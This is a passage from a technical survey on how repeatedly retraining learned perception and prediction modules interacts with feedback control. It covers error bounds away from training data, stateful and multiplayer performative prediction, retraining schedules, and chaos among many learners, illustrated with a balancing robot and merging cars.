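Learning the scale requires images taken at different leans, which good control makes rare. Suppose the engineers have 1,000 images and the noise in the labels has a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. If the lean varies with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the fitted scale is typically wrong by 0.8%. If the controller reduces that variation to 0.2 degrees, the scale is typically wrong by 8%. An 8% error hardly matters while the robot stands upright, but after a shove that tilts it by 10 degrees, the module's estimate is typically off by 0.8 degrees.

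Consecutive frames also contain much of the same information. When a − bk is 0.95, 1,000 frames determine the mean lean only about as well as 26 independent images. The sample sizes in the theorems on retraining assume independent data, so engineers cannot use the number of frames as the sample size.

None of this protects a trajectory predictor when the outcomes react to its predictions. In the merging example, the model family contained the correct mean speed, but the retraining gain was still q.

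### Bounding the error away from the training data

Thin coverage raises the question of how wrong a module can be in states that the recordings miss. Dean and colleagues answer it by bounding the perception error and the state's movement together. They assume that the dynamics are known and linear, that the image depends only on the state, and that the perception error changes by at most S per unit of distance from a training state, up to some radius r. Two inequalities follow:

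- error ≤ R₀ + S · (distance from the training data), where R₀ is the largest error on the training data;
- distance from the training data ≤ d + Φ · (largest error), where d is the distance that the system would reach with perfect perception, and Φ is the most by which the loop can amplify perception errors.

For the balancing robot with a − bk between 0 and 1, Φ is the factor from the table, because a constant bias is the worst kind of error for that loop. Substituting one inequality into the other gives

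largest error ≤ (R₀ + S·d)/(1 − SΦ).

This holds if SΦ is below 1 and the largest distance, (d + ΦR₀)/(1 − SΦ), is at most r. (The published formula has d in place of S·d, which is safe only if S is at most 1.)

Suppose that R₀ = 0.1 degrees, S = 0.2, d = 0.5 degrees and r = 1.5 degrees. With Φ = 2, the robot stays within about 1.17 degrees of the training data and the error stays within about 0.33 degrees. With Φ = 3, the distance could reach 2 degrees. The assumption holds only up to r, so there is no guarantee in this case. Dean and colleagues add the requirement that the distance stay within r to the optimization that chooses the controller. The resulting controller may follow its planned path less closely so that it reacts less to perception errors.

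An error that varies with the state also raises the sensitivity to retraining. If two modules differ by a constant and both have errors of slope S, the resulting shift in the state can be as large as Φ/(1 − SΦ) times that constant. For Φ = 2 and S = 0.3, this factor is 5, compared with 2 when S = 0.

The limit on SΦ can be exact. If a network underestimates the lean by a fraction S, the unstable robot with bk = 0.2 loses closed-loop stability when S reaches 0.5, which is 1/Φ. Dean and colleagues prove that for a class of systems, some error function with slope 1/Φ destabilizes the loop. For those systems, a general guarantee based only on S and Φ therefore cannot allow a larger SΦ.

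To estimate S, the engineers sample states densely around each training state, measure how quickly the error grows and add a margin. The number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables but does not depend on the number of pixels. With ten grid points per variable, four state variables require 10,000 samples around each training state.

The experiments simulated a point moving in a plane, with a controller that set its acceleration. In one version, the module located a blurry white circle in 64-by-64-pixel images. In another, it located a vehicle from dashboard images in the CARLA driving simulator, using either a convolutional network trained on about 30,000 images or visual odometry, which matches landmarks to a database of reference images. Across 200 runs for each setting, the robust controllers kept the system near its training data. Standard controllers, which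 ignore how perception errors depend on the state, drove the system away from that data until perception and control failed.

These tests used known dynamics and paths close to the training path. Within those limits, the guarantee has an advantage over a held-out score. It bounds the error at every state in the safe region, so it still holds if the system starts visiting some of those states more often than others. Retraining can invalidate the guarantee because the new network may have a different slope and training error, so engineers have to estimate both again and check the condition before deployment. Dean and colleagues also point out that if engineers use data from one controller to build another, the observations shift between the two, and any statistical guarantee has to account for this.

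### More recent perception-based controllers

In *VISION-SLS*, Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026) extend this approach to nonlinear dynamics. They compress each image into a few numbers with a pretrained vision network and a learned projection, and estimate an error bound that varies with the state. An optimizer chooses the planned path and the feedback together so that the system satisfies its safety constraints for every error within the bound. They tested the method on a simulated car and quadrotor with camera images of at least 512 by 512 pixels, a simulated humanoid with 59 state variables but no camera, and a real wheeled robot with an onboard camera. The safety guarantee depends on the error bounds, which they calibrate from data.

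Their controller also deliberately moves to places where its observations are more informative, so retraining could shift the inputs in another way. If a new network has smaller errors on one side of a room, the planner may send the robot there more often, even if the network is unbiased.

*ATOM-CBF* (2025) criticizes earlier methods because error bounds fitted to familiar data can fail on unfamiliar images. Its safety filter widens the assumed error margin in real time as the module's measured uncertainty grows. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) instead corrects the module's output while the system runs. It relies on domain experts to specify which environmental factors to correct for. A factor they overlook could still cause uncorrected errors.

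### Retraining before the loop settles

The robot's mean lean takes up to 90 steps to adjust to a new module. At 50 steps per second, that is less than two seconds, a negligible part of a week's recordings. But other drivers may take months to get used to an automated car, and until then the data still partly reflect the previous module.

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, model this by letting each distribution depend on the one before it. They replace the distribution map with a transition map:

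d_t = Tr(d_{t−1}; θ_t).

A control loop fits this form because its current state and the module together determine the distribution of the next state. A stable solution now consists of a distribution that stays the same while the module runs and a module that fits that distribution best.

The transition map has **joint sensitivity** ε if

W₁(Tr(d₁; θ₁), Tr(d₂; θ₂)) ≤ ε·W₁(d₁, d₂) + ε‖θ₁ − θ₂‖.

If ε is below 1, running the same module for long enough leads to a single settled distribution, whatever the starting point. Brown and colleagues show that the settled distributions of two modules differ by at most ε/(1 − ε) per unit difference in parameters. This bound has the same form as the loop formula, but ε replaces both the loop's memory, a − bk, and the module's effect per step, bk. Using one constant for both can make the bound loose. For the robot with a = 1.1 and bk = 0.2, ε must be 0.9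 to cover the memory, so the bound is 9, whereas the true factor is 2.

Retraining after every step converges to a unique stable pair if

ε(1 + β/γ) < 1,

where β and γ are the smoothness and curvature of the loss from the single-module theorem. That theorem required only ε < γ/β. Brown and colleagues show why this is no longer enough with an outcome that equals 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the previous outcome and θ the current forecast. The best fit to the latest outcome is the outcome itself, so each round replaces θ by 1 + 2εθ. For this loss γ/β = 1, but with ε = 0.6 the forecasts run 1, 2.2, 3.64 and so on without limit.

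Waiting for the data to settle would not help in this example. The settled outcome is (1 + εθ)/(1 − ε), which gives a retraining gain of 1.5 for ε = 0.6. Substituting the settled sensitivity, ε/(1 − ε), into the original theorem and rearranging gives the new condition, so the guarantee is no stricter for engineers who retrain early than for those who wait.

Early retraining can even be the safer choice. One of the transition maps in the paper assumes that a fraction δ of the data adapts to the current module in each round, while the rest stays as it was:

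Tr(d; θ) = (1 − δ)d + δD(θ).

Applied to the merging example, retraining after every round gives

θ_{t+1} = (1 − δ)θ_t + δ(10 + qθ_t).

This is a partial update in which the drivers' slow reaction, rather than the engineers, sets the step size. If q = −1.2 and half the drivers adapt in each round, the retraining gain is −0.1 and the forecast converges quickly. The cycle returns if the engineers wait for every driver to adapt before retraining.

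Transitional data are more dangerous for testing because they can hide most of a module's error. In the earlier case with q = 0.5, the engineers replaced a forecast of 16 m/s with one of 18 m/s, which turned out to be 1 m/s too low. If only a tenth of the drivers adapt in each round, the new module seems to be off by 0.1 m/s after the first round, and the full error appears later.

Brown and colleagues tested both schedules on Perdomo and colleagues' simulated loan applicants, split into three groups. One group responded to the current classifier, one to the previous classifier, and one to the classifier before that. Retraining only every third round let all three groups respond to the latest classifier before the next retraining. At the two weaker response settings, this schedule needed fewer retrainings to converge, but retraining every round took less time in every setting they tried.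 At the same two settings, accuracy was high long before the classifier stopped changing.

They acknowledge that there is no clear way to verify in practice that a fixed transition map exists, let alone to measure its sensitivity. The laws of motion supply much of the map for a robot, but there is still no clear way to verify that a fixed map describes the habits of other drivers.

With memory, choosing which module to deploy is in principle a reinforcement learning problem. Kehrenberg and colleagues argue that specialized methods are more efficient because each deployment provides samples from the current distribution, and these samples give more information about the best next module than a single reward would.

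If the engineers keep changing the module, they still never sample the settled distribution. *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* (He, Bolognani and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a two-part update. One part fits the current samples, and the other accounts for how the decision will move the settled state. The method needs an estimate of how far the settled state moves per unit change in the decision. For the robot's bias, the estimate would be −bk/(1 − a + bk), which the engineers can calculate directly if they know the dynamics. The paper demonstrates the method on models of political opinion and recommender systems.

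### When the dynamics react to the controller

So far a and b have stayed fixed while the module changed. *Performative Control for Linear Dynamical Systems* (Cai, Han and Cao, 2024) studies systems whose dynamics change with the control policy. Its examples are a famous investor whose strategy changes how the public trades, and an automated vehicle that changes how pedestrians and nearby cars behave.

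The state x_t, a vector, follows

x_{t+1} = (A + Δ_t)x_t + Bu_t + w_t

over a run of T steps. A is a fixed matrix, and Δ_t is a random change in the dynamics whose distribution depends on the policy. The controller combines ordinary feedback with a response to the last H disturbances:

u_t = −Kx_t + M₁w_{t−1} + … + M_H w_{t−H}.

K is fixed, and learning adjusts only the matrices M₁ to M_H, together called M. For given disturbances and changes in the dynamics, the states and commands are linear in M. A cost that is convex in states and commands is therefore convex in M.

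Let C(M, N) be the expected total cost of policy N when the dynamics react as if policy M were running. This corresponds to the decoupled risk. A policy is a **performatively stable control** solution if it is the best response to the dynamics that it causes:

M_PS minimizes C(M_PS, N) over all allowed N.

Each time step has its own sensitivity ε_t, the most that the distribution of Δ_t can move per unit change in the policy. Cai and colleagues prove that a unique stable policy exists, and that repeated retraining converges to it at a linear rate, if

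Σ ε_t·(ν_{t+1} + ν_{t+2} + … + ν_T) < c, summed over t = 0 to T − 1.

The weight ν_i grows with the bound on the size of the state at step i, and c is the guaranteed curvature of the total cost. The left side divided by c bounds the retraining gain, much as εβ/γ does for a single module. A reaction at step t affects every later state, so its sensitivity counts once for each remaining step, and an early reaction counts more than an equally strong late one.

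How much more depends on stability:

- If the dynamics always shrink the state at a steady rate, it is enough for the plain sum of the sensitivities to stay below a threshold. Their order does not matter.
- If the dynamics always enlarge the state by at least a factor ζ > 1, the condition can hold only if each ε_t is below a constant times 1/(ζ^{T−t} − 1). With ζ = 1.1 and T = 60, the limit for the first step is about 3,000 times stricter than the limit for the last.

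The curvature c depends on the disturbances. Without them, every choice of M would produce the same commands, and the data could not distinguish between policies. The guaranteed value of c can also be tiny because it contains the factor ρ²/(64κ¹⁰). Here, ρ is the fraction by which the fixed part of the dynamics, with feedback K, shrinks the state per step, and κ ≥ 1 allows for temporary growth. For ρ = 0.1 and κ = 2, the factor is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. A real system could fail this condition by a wide margin and still settle.

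Cai and colleagues also propose a gradient method that runs a policy for all T steps, computes the gradient of the total cost, and then updates the policy with one gradient step. Under the same condition and with suitable step sizes, the squared distance from the stable policy shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of runs.

One test of this method used a simulated investor who trades 10 stocks over 60 days and wants to limit risk. The policy sets how the investor divides money among the stocks, which affects the dynamics of the returns. The test assigned the same 60 sensitivities, from about 10⁻⁷ to 0.136, to the days in ascending, descending or random order. With stable dynamics, the policy converged for all three orders. With unstable dynamics, it diverged for the descending and random orders, where large sensitivities came early, and the costs were much higher than for the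 ascending order. When the dynamics could be stable on some days and unstable on others, the policy converged for all three orders.

This agrees with the theory, but the setup is hard to interpret. According to the appendix, the researchers drew each volatility from a normal distribution centred on the logarithm of that day's sensitivity, then clipped it to between −0.6 and 0.6. The natural logarithm of 0.136 is about −2, so this procedure would set nearly every volatility to −0.6, whatever the order. The simulation presumably worked differently from the description.

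A stable policy probably exists in the unstable case too, but the gradient method fails to reach it. The existence result of Perdomo and colleagues does not require weak feedback, and the same kind of argument seems to apply here. The researchers attribute the divergence to the absence of a stable policy, but their proof does not show this, because its condition is sufficient but not necessary.

In performative reinforcement learning, a related field, both the transition probabilities and the rewards can depend on the deployed policy. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier work used repeated retraining to find stable policies, but these can perform worse than the best available policy. Cai and colleagues note that the first studies covered only finite sets of states and actions, whereas a vehicle's position and steering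 vary continuously.

Neither the theory nor the simulation of Cai and colleagues includes a perception module. Their method observes the state and the current dynamics exactly and calculates each disturbance from them. A camera's errors would make this calculation wrong. For the balancing robot with a = 1.1, a constant camera bias of 1 degree would look like a steady push of −0.1 degrees per step, and the policy would respond to this nonexistent push.

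## Several modules retrained in the same loop

A car's software usually contains more than one learned module. Suppose the merging car now faces a main road with two lanes. One module forecasts the speed of cars in the near lane as θ₁ m/s, and another forecasts the speed of cars in the far lane as θ₂ m/s. The planner uses the far-lane forecast to judge whether a driver in the near lane can move over to make room. If either forecast is high, the planner waits, nobody changes lanes, and the traffic in both lanes keeps its speed. With invented numbers, the mean speeds are

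near lane: −2 + 0.3θ₁ + 0.9θ₂,

far lane: −2 + 0.9θ₁ + 0.3θ₂.

A forecast of 10 m/s for each lane is stable. Suppose both modules instead forecast 11 m/s. If the engineers repeatedly retrain only the near-lane module, the retraining gain is 0.3 and its forecast settles at about 11.3 m/s. The far-lane module settles in the same way if they retrain only that one, so testing one module at a time would show no instability. But if they retrain both modules in every round, both forecasts go to 11.2, 11.44, 11.73 m/s and so on, each 1.2 times as far from 10 as the one before.

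The four gains form a matrix B, with each module's own gain on the diagonal and the cross gains off the diagonal. Retraining both modules at once multiplies their distances from the stable forecasts by B. This converges from every starting point if and only if all eigenvalues of B are smaller than 1 in absolute value. Here they are 1.2 and −0.6. If both forecasts are too high by the same amount, the effects add up (0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2) and the errors grow. If one is too high and the other equally too low, the effects partly cancel (0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6) and the errors die out. Smaller steps would not make this pair converge, because a shared error moves the outcomes in the same direction by 1.2 times its size, so even a partial step increases it.

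### Modules as players in a game

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) treats this kind of problem as a game. Player i chooses the parameters θ_i of one module, whose data follow a distribution D_i(θ) that depends on the parameters of all n modules, θ = (θ₁, …, θ_n). The game is **separable** if each player's loss depends only on that player's own parameters and data. The modules then affect one another only through the data.

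A **stable equilibrium** is a set of modules θ* such that, for every i,

θ*_i minimizes E[ℓ_i(z_i; φ_i)] over all φ_i, with z_i drawn from D_i(θ*).

At a performatively stable point, each module is the best fit to the data that all the modules produce together, but a player might still gain by switching modules because the switch would change the data. In a Nash equilibrium of the full game, no player could gain by switching, even with that change taken into account.

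Let β_i and γ_i be the smoothness and curvature of player i's loss, as in the single-module theorem, and let ε_i be the sensitivity of player i's data to all the modules:

W₁(D_i(θ), D_i(θ′)) ≤ ε_i‖θ − θ′‖.

For separable losses, Narang and colleagues prove that there is exactly one stable equilibrium, and that retraining all modules at once converges to it at a linear rate, if

√(Σ (β_iε_i/γ_i)²) < 1.

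(They write γ_i for the sensitivity and α_i for the curvature, so in their notation the terms are (β_iγ_i/α_i)².)

The proof builds on the one for a single module:

1. Take two sets of deployed modules, θ and θ′, and let a and b be the sets that retraining returns. Because the losses are separable, each a_i and b_i solves an ordinary fitting problem. The single-module argument therefore gives ‖a_i − b_i‖ ≤ (β_iε_i/γ_i)‖θ − θ′‖.
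2. The squared distance between a and b is the sum of the squared distances between their modules, so ‖a − b‖² ≤ Σ (β_iε_i/γ_i)²·‖θ − θ′‖².
3. Taking the square root shows that one round multiplies distances by at most the number in the condition. If that number is below 1, Banach's theorem supplies the unique fixed point and the convergence.

The condition becomes harder to meet as modules are added, even if the modules don't affect each other. Three such modules whose own gains are each 0.6 would settle, but they don't meet the condition because √(3 × 0.36) is 1.04, which is above 1.

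Narang and colleagues also cover losses that are not separable. Each round of retraining then requires finding a Nash equilibrium of the game on fixed data, which is harder than fitting each module separately. If the players instead take one exact gradient step per deployment, the proof requires a stricter limit of about 0.29. For noisy gradient steps, the analysis allows values up to 1 if the steps are small enough, but the noise leaves a residual error unless the steps shrink over time.

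### From firms to a perception stack

The players in the paper are firms and universities. Mapping services forecast travel times that depend on the routes they all recommend, universities choose admission rules that applicants adapt to, and ride-sharing platforms set prices based on forecasts of demand. The numerical experiments use a synthetic example and data from ride-sharing. Applying the theorem to the modules inside a car is an analogy, and several of its assumptions may fail there.

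Separability holds if engineers train an object detector and a trajectory predictor on separate losses. It fails if the two share network layers, or if engineers train them together to minimize the planner's errors. The curvature condition fails for neural networks in general, as it does for a single module.

The sensitivities are also a problem when one module's output is another module's input. Suppose a camera network passes a list of internal features to a predictor. After retraining, the network might encode the same scene in completely different features, and the old predictor would receive inputs unlike any it was trained on. A network that outputs positions in metres largely avoids this, because the meaning of its output stays fixed.

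A perception stack may be easier than a market in one respect. As with the balancing robot, if a camera network's model family contains the true relation and the data has enough coverage, what the network learns does not depend on which images the other modules lead to, so every gain in its row of B is zero. If the predictor's own gain is 0.5 and the cross gain from the network to the predictor is 5, the matrix has rows (0, 0) and (5, 0.5), and its eigenvalues are 0 and 0.5. The network stops changing after one round, and the predictor then settles by itself. The condition of Narang and colleagues gives 5.02 for this pair, which would be a false alarm because retraining does settle.

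Coupling is dangerous when the best version of each module depends on the other. That can happen with two trajectory predictors when the outcomes they predict react to the planner, or with two perception modules from model families too small to fit all their images.

### The order of retraining

Companies rarely retrain every module on the same day. Different teams may work in turn, each improving its own module while the others stay fixed. Write b₁₁ and b₂₂ for the own gains, b₁₂ for the effect of module 2 on module 1, and b₂₁ for the reverse effect. If the engineers retrain module 1 until it settles while module 2 stays fixed, module 1 ends up at b₁₂/(1 − b₁₁) times module 2's distance from equilibrium. If they then do the same with module 2, the whole cycle has a gain of

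b₁₂b₂₁/[(1 − b₁₁)(1 − b₂₂)].

The table gives the size of the gain per cycle for three pairs of modules under four schedules. Retraining converges when the number is below 1.

| Own gains | Cross gains | Both at once | One round each, in turn | Module 1 until it settles, then module 2 once | Each until it settles, in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.34 | 1.46 | 1.65 |
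| −0.5, −0.5 | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.6, −0.6 | 0.78 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 1.44 |

With own gains of −0.5 and cross gains of 0.9, retraining both modules at once diverges. If one forecast is 1 m/s too high and the other 1 m/s too low, the next errors are −1.4 and 1.4 m/s. Retraining converges if the modules take turns, each settling while the other is held fixed. Because each module is self-defeating, settling reduces the effect of its partner's error from 0.9 to 0.9/1.5 = 0.6, so a full round of two turns multiplies the error by 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

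With own gains of 0.5 and cross gains of 0.6 and −0.6, the opposite happens. Retraining both modules at once makes the errors circle around the equilibrium and shrink to 0.78 times their size each round. But if one module is retrained until it settles while the other is held fixed, its self-fulfilling effect amplifies its response to the other's error from 0.6 to 0.6/(1 − 0.5) = 1.2. If module 2 starts 1 m/s too high, module 1 settles 1.2 m/s too high, and module 2 then settles 1.44 m/s too low. The errors grow again in the next cycle, even though each team would see its own module converge every time.

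This pair also shows that the theorem's condition is not necessary. With the loss ½(y − θ)², each β_iε_i/γ_i is √(0.5² + 0.6²) = 0.78, so the root of the sum of squares is 1.10, yet simultaneous retraining converges. The single-module theorem of Perdomo and colleagues proves this convergence, because when the losses are separable, retraining all modules at once is the same as retraining one large module whose loss is the sum of theirs. The combined data has sensitivity ε = 0.78, and β and γ are both 1, so βε/γ is below 1, as the single-module theorem requires.

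Both of these pairs converge if the engineers alternate between the modules after every round. This is not a general rule, but it suggests that teams should not wait for one module to settle completely before retraining the others. Both pairs also converge if the engineers retrain both modules at once on all the data gathered so far, but the pair with an eigenvalue of 1.2 still diverges. The no-regret theorem in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* extends to several learners with no condition on their coupling, but each draw from the stable mixture must take all the modules from the same round.

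### Who affects whom

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, replace the single number in the theorem by a matrix of bounds. Let a_ij be the most that the gradient of module i's expected loss can change per unit change in module j. Dividing by the curvature μ_i of module i's expected loss gives the entry

Γ_ij = a_ij/μ_i,

which bounds how far module j can move the best version of module i. If the largest eigenvalue of Γ, in size, is below 1, retraining all modules at once converges to a unique stable equilibrium.

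For quadratic losses with one parameter per module and a linear response without noise, they show that the older condition uses the square root of the sum of the squares of all entries in Γ. This is never smaller than the largest eigenvalue and can be much larger. In a ring of nine modules where each affects only the next, with a gain of 0.5, the largest eigenvalue is 0.5 but the square root is 1.5. The three unconnected modules with gains of 0.6 also pass the new test.

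The proof uses positive weights q_i and a number α < 1 such that Σ_j Γ_ij q_j ≤ αq_i for every i. It measures the distance from equilibrium by M = max ‖θ_i − θ*_i‖/q_i, the largest weighted distance of any module. Retraining one module leaves its weighted distance at most αM and doesn't change the others. Once the engineers have retrained every module at least once, in any order, M is at most α times its starting value. A stack that passes the test therefore converges to equilibrium under all four schedules in the table.

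The drawback of this robustness is that Γ contains only sizes, not signs. For the last two pairs in the table, its largest eigenvalue is 1.4 and 1.1 respectively, so both fail the test, although each converges under some schedules.

Mahrous and Di Pietro also show that no general guarantee can hold when the largest eigenvalue exceeds 1. For a largest eigenvalue of 1 + δ, they construct noisy systems in which every learner that works separately, using only local information, accumulates excess loss in proportion to the number of rounds. A module's excess loss is its risk minus that of the best module for the data it currently faces. The result covers on the order of 1/δ rounds, or only about five for an eigenvalue of 1.2. It is also a worst-case result for learners that do not share information. Engineers who own the whole stack can pool the data from all modules and coordinate the updates,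 so the bound need not apply to them.

### Conditions that engineers can estimate

A matrix of gradient bounds is still hard to obtain before deployment. Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, propose estimating such bounds during retraining. Their sensitivity ε̂_i is the most that the expected gradient of player i's loss changes, at fixed parameters, per unit change in the deployed modules. This avoids both the smoothness constant β_i and the earth mover's distance. Retraining converges if

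√(Σ ε̂_i²) < α,

where α is the curvature of the game on fixed data. For separable losses, the smallest curvature among the players' losses will do. The paper's algorithm estimates each ε̂_i from past rounds and adjusts the losses to make α large enough. In simulated games about prediction platforms, oil trading and ride-sharing prices, Zhong and colleagues report lower losses and faster convergence than with five earlier methods.

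The theorem requires a finite ε̂_i over the whole region that retraining covers, so it does not apply to every map, despite the phrase "arbitrary data distribution maps" in the paper's title. The largest change observed so far is only a lower bound on ε̂_i. In the example with two manoeuvres, no finite value exists because the response jumps.

Raising the curvature with a penalty can bias the forecasts, as it did for a single module. In the two-lane example, adding ¼θ² to each module's loss ½(y − θ)² lowers the largest eigenvalue from 1.2 to 0.8 but moves the equilibrium from 10 to −6.7 m/s.

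*Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) studies retraining on finite data, where each player fits every new module to N data points. The fitted modules are approximately normally distributed around the ones that unlimited data would give, with a covariance that includes errors carried over from all earlier rounds. Engineers could use this distribution to put confidence intervals around a retrained stack. The result assumes the summed-squares condition of Narang and colleagues, so it does not cover strongly coupled modules.

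To see how the errors accumulate, suppose two modules each have an own gain of 0.3 and a cross gain of 0.6, which meets the condition with a value of 0.95. Speeds in each lane have a standard deviation of 2 m/s, and each fit uses 100 cars per lane. The typical long-run error of each forecast would be 0.21 m/s without the cross gains, but is 0.36 m/s with them. The two errors also have a correlation of 0.65, even though the two lanes' recordings vary independently. An engineer who uses one module to catch the other's mistakes would therefore have less protection than the separate error rates suggest.

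### When the learned parts are policies

Learned controllers are harder to compare with alternatives than predictors are. Alternative predictors can be scored on the same recordings, because a different prediction does not change an outcome already recorded, but a different action would have led to different states. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that this weakens the guarantees for mixtures of versions, whether there is one learner or several.

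In this setting, each of n players has a policy that assigns probabilities to a finite set of actions in each of a finite number of states. The deployed policies together determine the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. A mixture of policies is globally stable if no player could do better with any other fixed policy in the environments that the mixture produces. Local stability is a weaker condition that weights the possible improvements by how often the deployed policies visit each state, rather than by how often the alternative policy would.

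For example, if all deployed policies brake before a junction, the mistakes they would make beyond it don't affect the local test. A policy that crosses the junction and then drives well could still be much better. Mandal constructs a chain of states in which local stability can be achieved exactly, but every mixture fails the global test by at least a fixed amount.

Local stability needs no assumption about the environment's response, which may be discontinuous. Each player can reach it by gradually shifting probability towards actions that have done better, and the remaining gap falls as 1/√T over T rounds. The paper's global stability result for several players applies only to potential games, in which a single function tracks every player's gains from changing policy, and that function must change little as the deployed policies change. Even then, some gap may remain. A planner and a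 predictor that serve the same passengers might come close to this condition, but competing drivers often would not. The paper's model also uses finite sets of states and actions, which excludes continuous steering and braking.

### Many learners and chaos

Influence that is harmless in one learner can add up across many. Suppose that n car makers each deploy a module that forecasts the speed of the same traffic, and that its mean speed is

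10 − 0.2(θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_n).

A single maker would have a retraining gain of −0.2. If all n makers retrain at once on the same traffic, their forecasts are identical after one round, and the common forecast has a gain of −0.2n. It converges with four makers, alternates forever with five, and diverges with six. If each maker moves only a tenth of the way to the new fit, retraining converges with up to 94 makers, but any fixed step size fails with enough makers.

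Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, prove that learners in a similar situation can behave chaotically. All the learners predict the same outcome, and learner i pushes that outcome away from its own prediction with strength λ_i. Each prediction is a weighted sum of features, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The learners use exponentiated gradient descent, which multiplies each weight by a factor that is smaller for weights that contribute more to the error, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

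With two features and identical starting points, a single weight p describes every learner, and each round replaces it with

p′ = p/[p + (1 − p)·exp(u(p − v))].

Here v is the stable weight, and u grows with the learning rate and with the total influence L = Σλ_i. Near the stable weight, the gain is 1 − u·v(1 − v). In the paper's simulation, v is 0.7 and u equals 1 + L for a learning rate of 0.05. Eight learners with an influence of 1 each would have a gain of −0.89 and could settle, while nine would have a gain of −1.1 and could not. At L = 14, the simulated weight and the loss both moved irregularly, even when the learners estimated their gradients from samples.

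The theorem covers any fixed learning rate that all learners share, provided the features are not too strongly correlated. Once L is large enough, there are cycles of every length and an uncountable set of starting points from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate. In practice, a tiny difference between two starting modules would make their later versions unpredictable. There is still a unique stable equilibrium, and in this model it also has the lowest total loss.

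Piliouras and Yu also prove that, for any fixed total influence, small enough learning rates lead to the equilibrium under some technical conditions. This is compatible with the earlier result because the safe learning rate shrinks as learners join. A single learner can also produce chaos, since one learner with an influence of 14 follows the same path as 14 learners with an influence of 1 each. With 14 companies, however, each might measure only its own modest influence and choose a learning rate that would be safe if it were alone. The model suits companies that forecast the same traffic better than it suits the parts of one car's software, which usually predict different things.

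### Fast and slow learners

Other road users also learn, and not necessarily at the same speed as the engineers. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies a decision-maker who trains a model while people adapt their behaviour to it. Earlier work assumed that people respond at once, which makes the decision-maker the leader, the side that moves first knowing that the other will respond. The paper shows that the relative speed of the updates determines who leads. The faster side becomes the follower because it has time to settle on its best response before the slower side moves again.

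Some ride-sharing drivers coordinated to log off together, waited until the pricing algorithm raised fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then logged back in. The algorithm updated quickly, so the drivers could plan around its response.

Following can be better than leading. In one model, a company fits a linear regression, and people can shift their features by a distance of up to 2 to raise their predicted outcome without changing the true outcome. If the company leads, people always shift by the full 2, so the company gives the features little weight. If the people lead, they stop at 1 because they know that a larger shift would reduce the weight. For a true coefficient vector of length 1, the company's excess loss falls from 0.4 to 0.25 when the people lead, and the gain in people's predicted outcome rises from 0.4 to 0.5. Zrnic and colleagues prove that both sides do at least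 as well when the people lead in this model and in a similar one with logistic regression, and their simulations of the logistic model show the same result.

If a company retrains its cars every week and drivers change their habits over months, the drivers are the leaders. They could teach next month's cars to hold back by cutting in front of automated cars now. They probably would not, because a single driver has little effect on the training data and gains little from the result. The theorems assume that the population is one player that learns to pursue a common interest. This assumption fits an organized group of ride-sharing drivers better than ordinary traffic.

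A leader chooses its module based on the results after everyone else has adapted. Zrnic and colleagues let the slower side do this by deploying slightly altered versions and comparing the resulting losses. Ordinary retraining fits only the latest data and ignores the part of the gradient that comes from the others' response to the module, so retraining slowly is not enough to make the company a leader.

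The relative speed of retraining matters for the same reason. In the pair with own gains of −0.5 and cross gains of 0.9, if engineers retrain one module so rarely that the other settles between its updates, the slow module has an effective gain of 0.04 instead of −0.5. Its data already include the fast module's response, so a gain measured while the fast module was frozen would be wrong for the system in use.

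## Why a stable module can still control badly

Suppose the engineers have retrained the merging car's module until its forecast stopped changing. If the approaching cars average 10 − 0.5θ m/s when the module forecasts θ m/s, the forecast settles at 6.67 m/s, which matches the cars' actual average. But the road authority wants traffic at this junction to move at 8 m/s. A forecast of 4 m/s would achieve that, because the planner would merge more gently and the other cars would average 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 8 m/s. That forecast would be 4 m/s too low, but the accurate one leaves traffic 1.33 m/s slower than the authority wants.

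### Three targets

The engineers could aim for the stable module, the module with the lowest performative risk, or the module with the lowest control cost. In the merging example, the first two have coincided so far because the spread of speeds did not depend on the forecast. Suppose instead that a higher forecast makes the planner accelerate harder, and that drivers differ more in how they react to hard acceleration. If the variance of their speeds is 1.5θ and the loss is (y − θ)², the performative risk is

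PR(θ) = (10 − 1.5θ)² + 1.5θ.

All three targets now differ. The control cost here is the gap between the mean speed and 8 m/s.

| Module | Forecast (m/s) | Mean speed (m/s) | Performative risk | Gap to 8 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 6.67 | 6.67 | 10.0 | 1.33 |
| Lowest performative risk | 6.33 | 6.83 | 9.75 | 1.17 |
| Lowest control cost | 4 | 8 | 22 | 0 |

The optimal module forecasts 0.5 m/s too low because, as with the optimal module for the biased coin, the bias makes the outcome easier to predict. A lower forecast leads to gentler merges, and drivers differ less in how they react to those.

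### The part of the gradient that retraining ignores

Performative risk is the decoupled risk DPR(θ, θ), so the parameters enter it twice, once through the data and once through the module that the engineers evaluate on those data. By the chain rule, its gradient has two parts:

∇PR(θ) = ∇₂DPR(θ, θ) + ∇₁DPR(θ, θ).

The term ∇₂ measures how the loss changes if the module changes while the data stay fixed. Retraining follows this term and stops when it is zero, without accounting for ∇₁, which measures how the loss changes if the data shift while the module under evaluation stays fixed.

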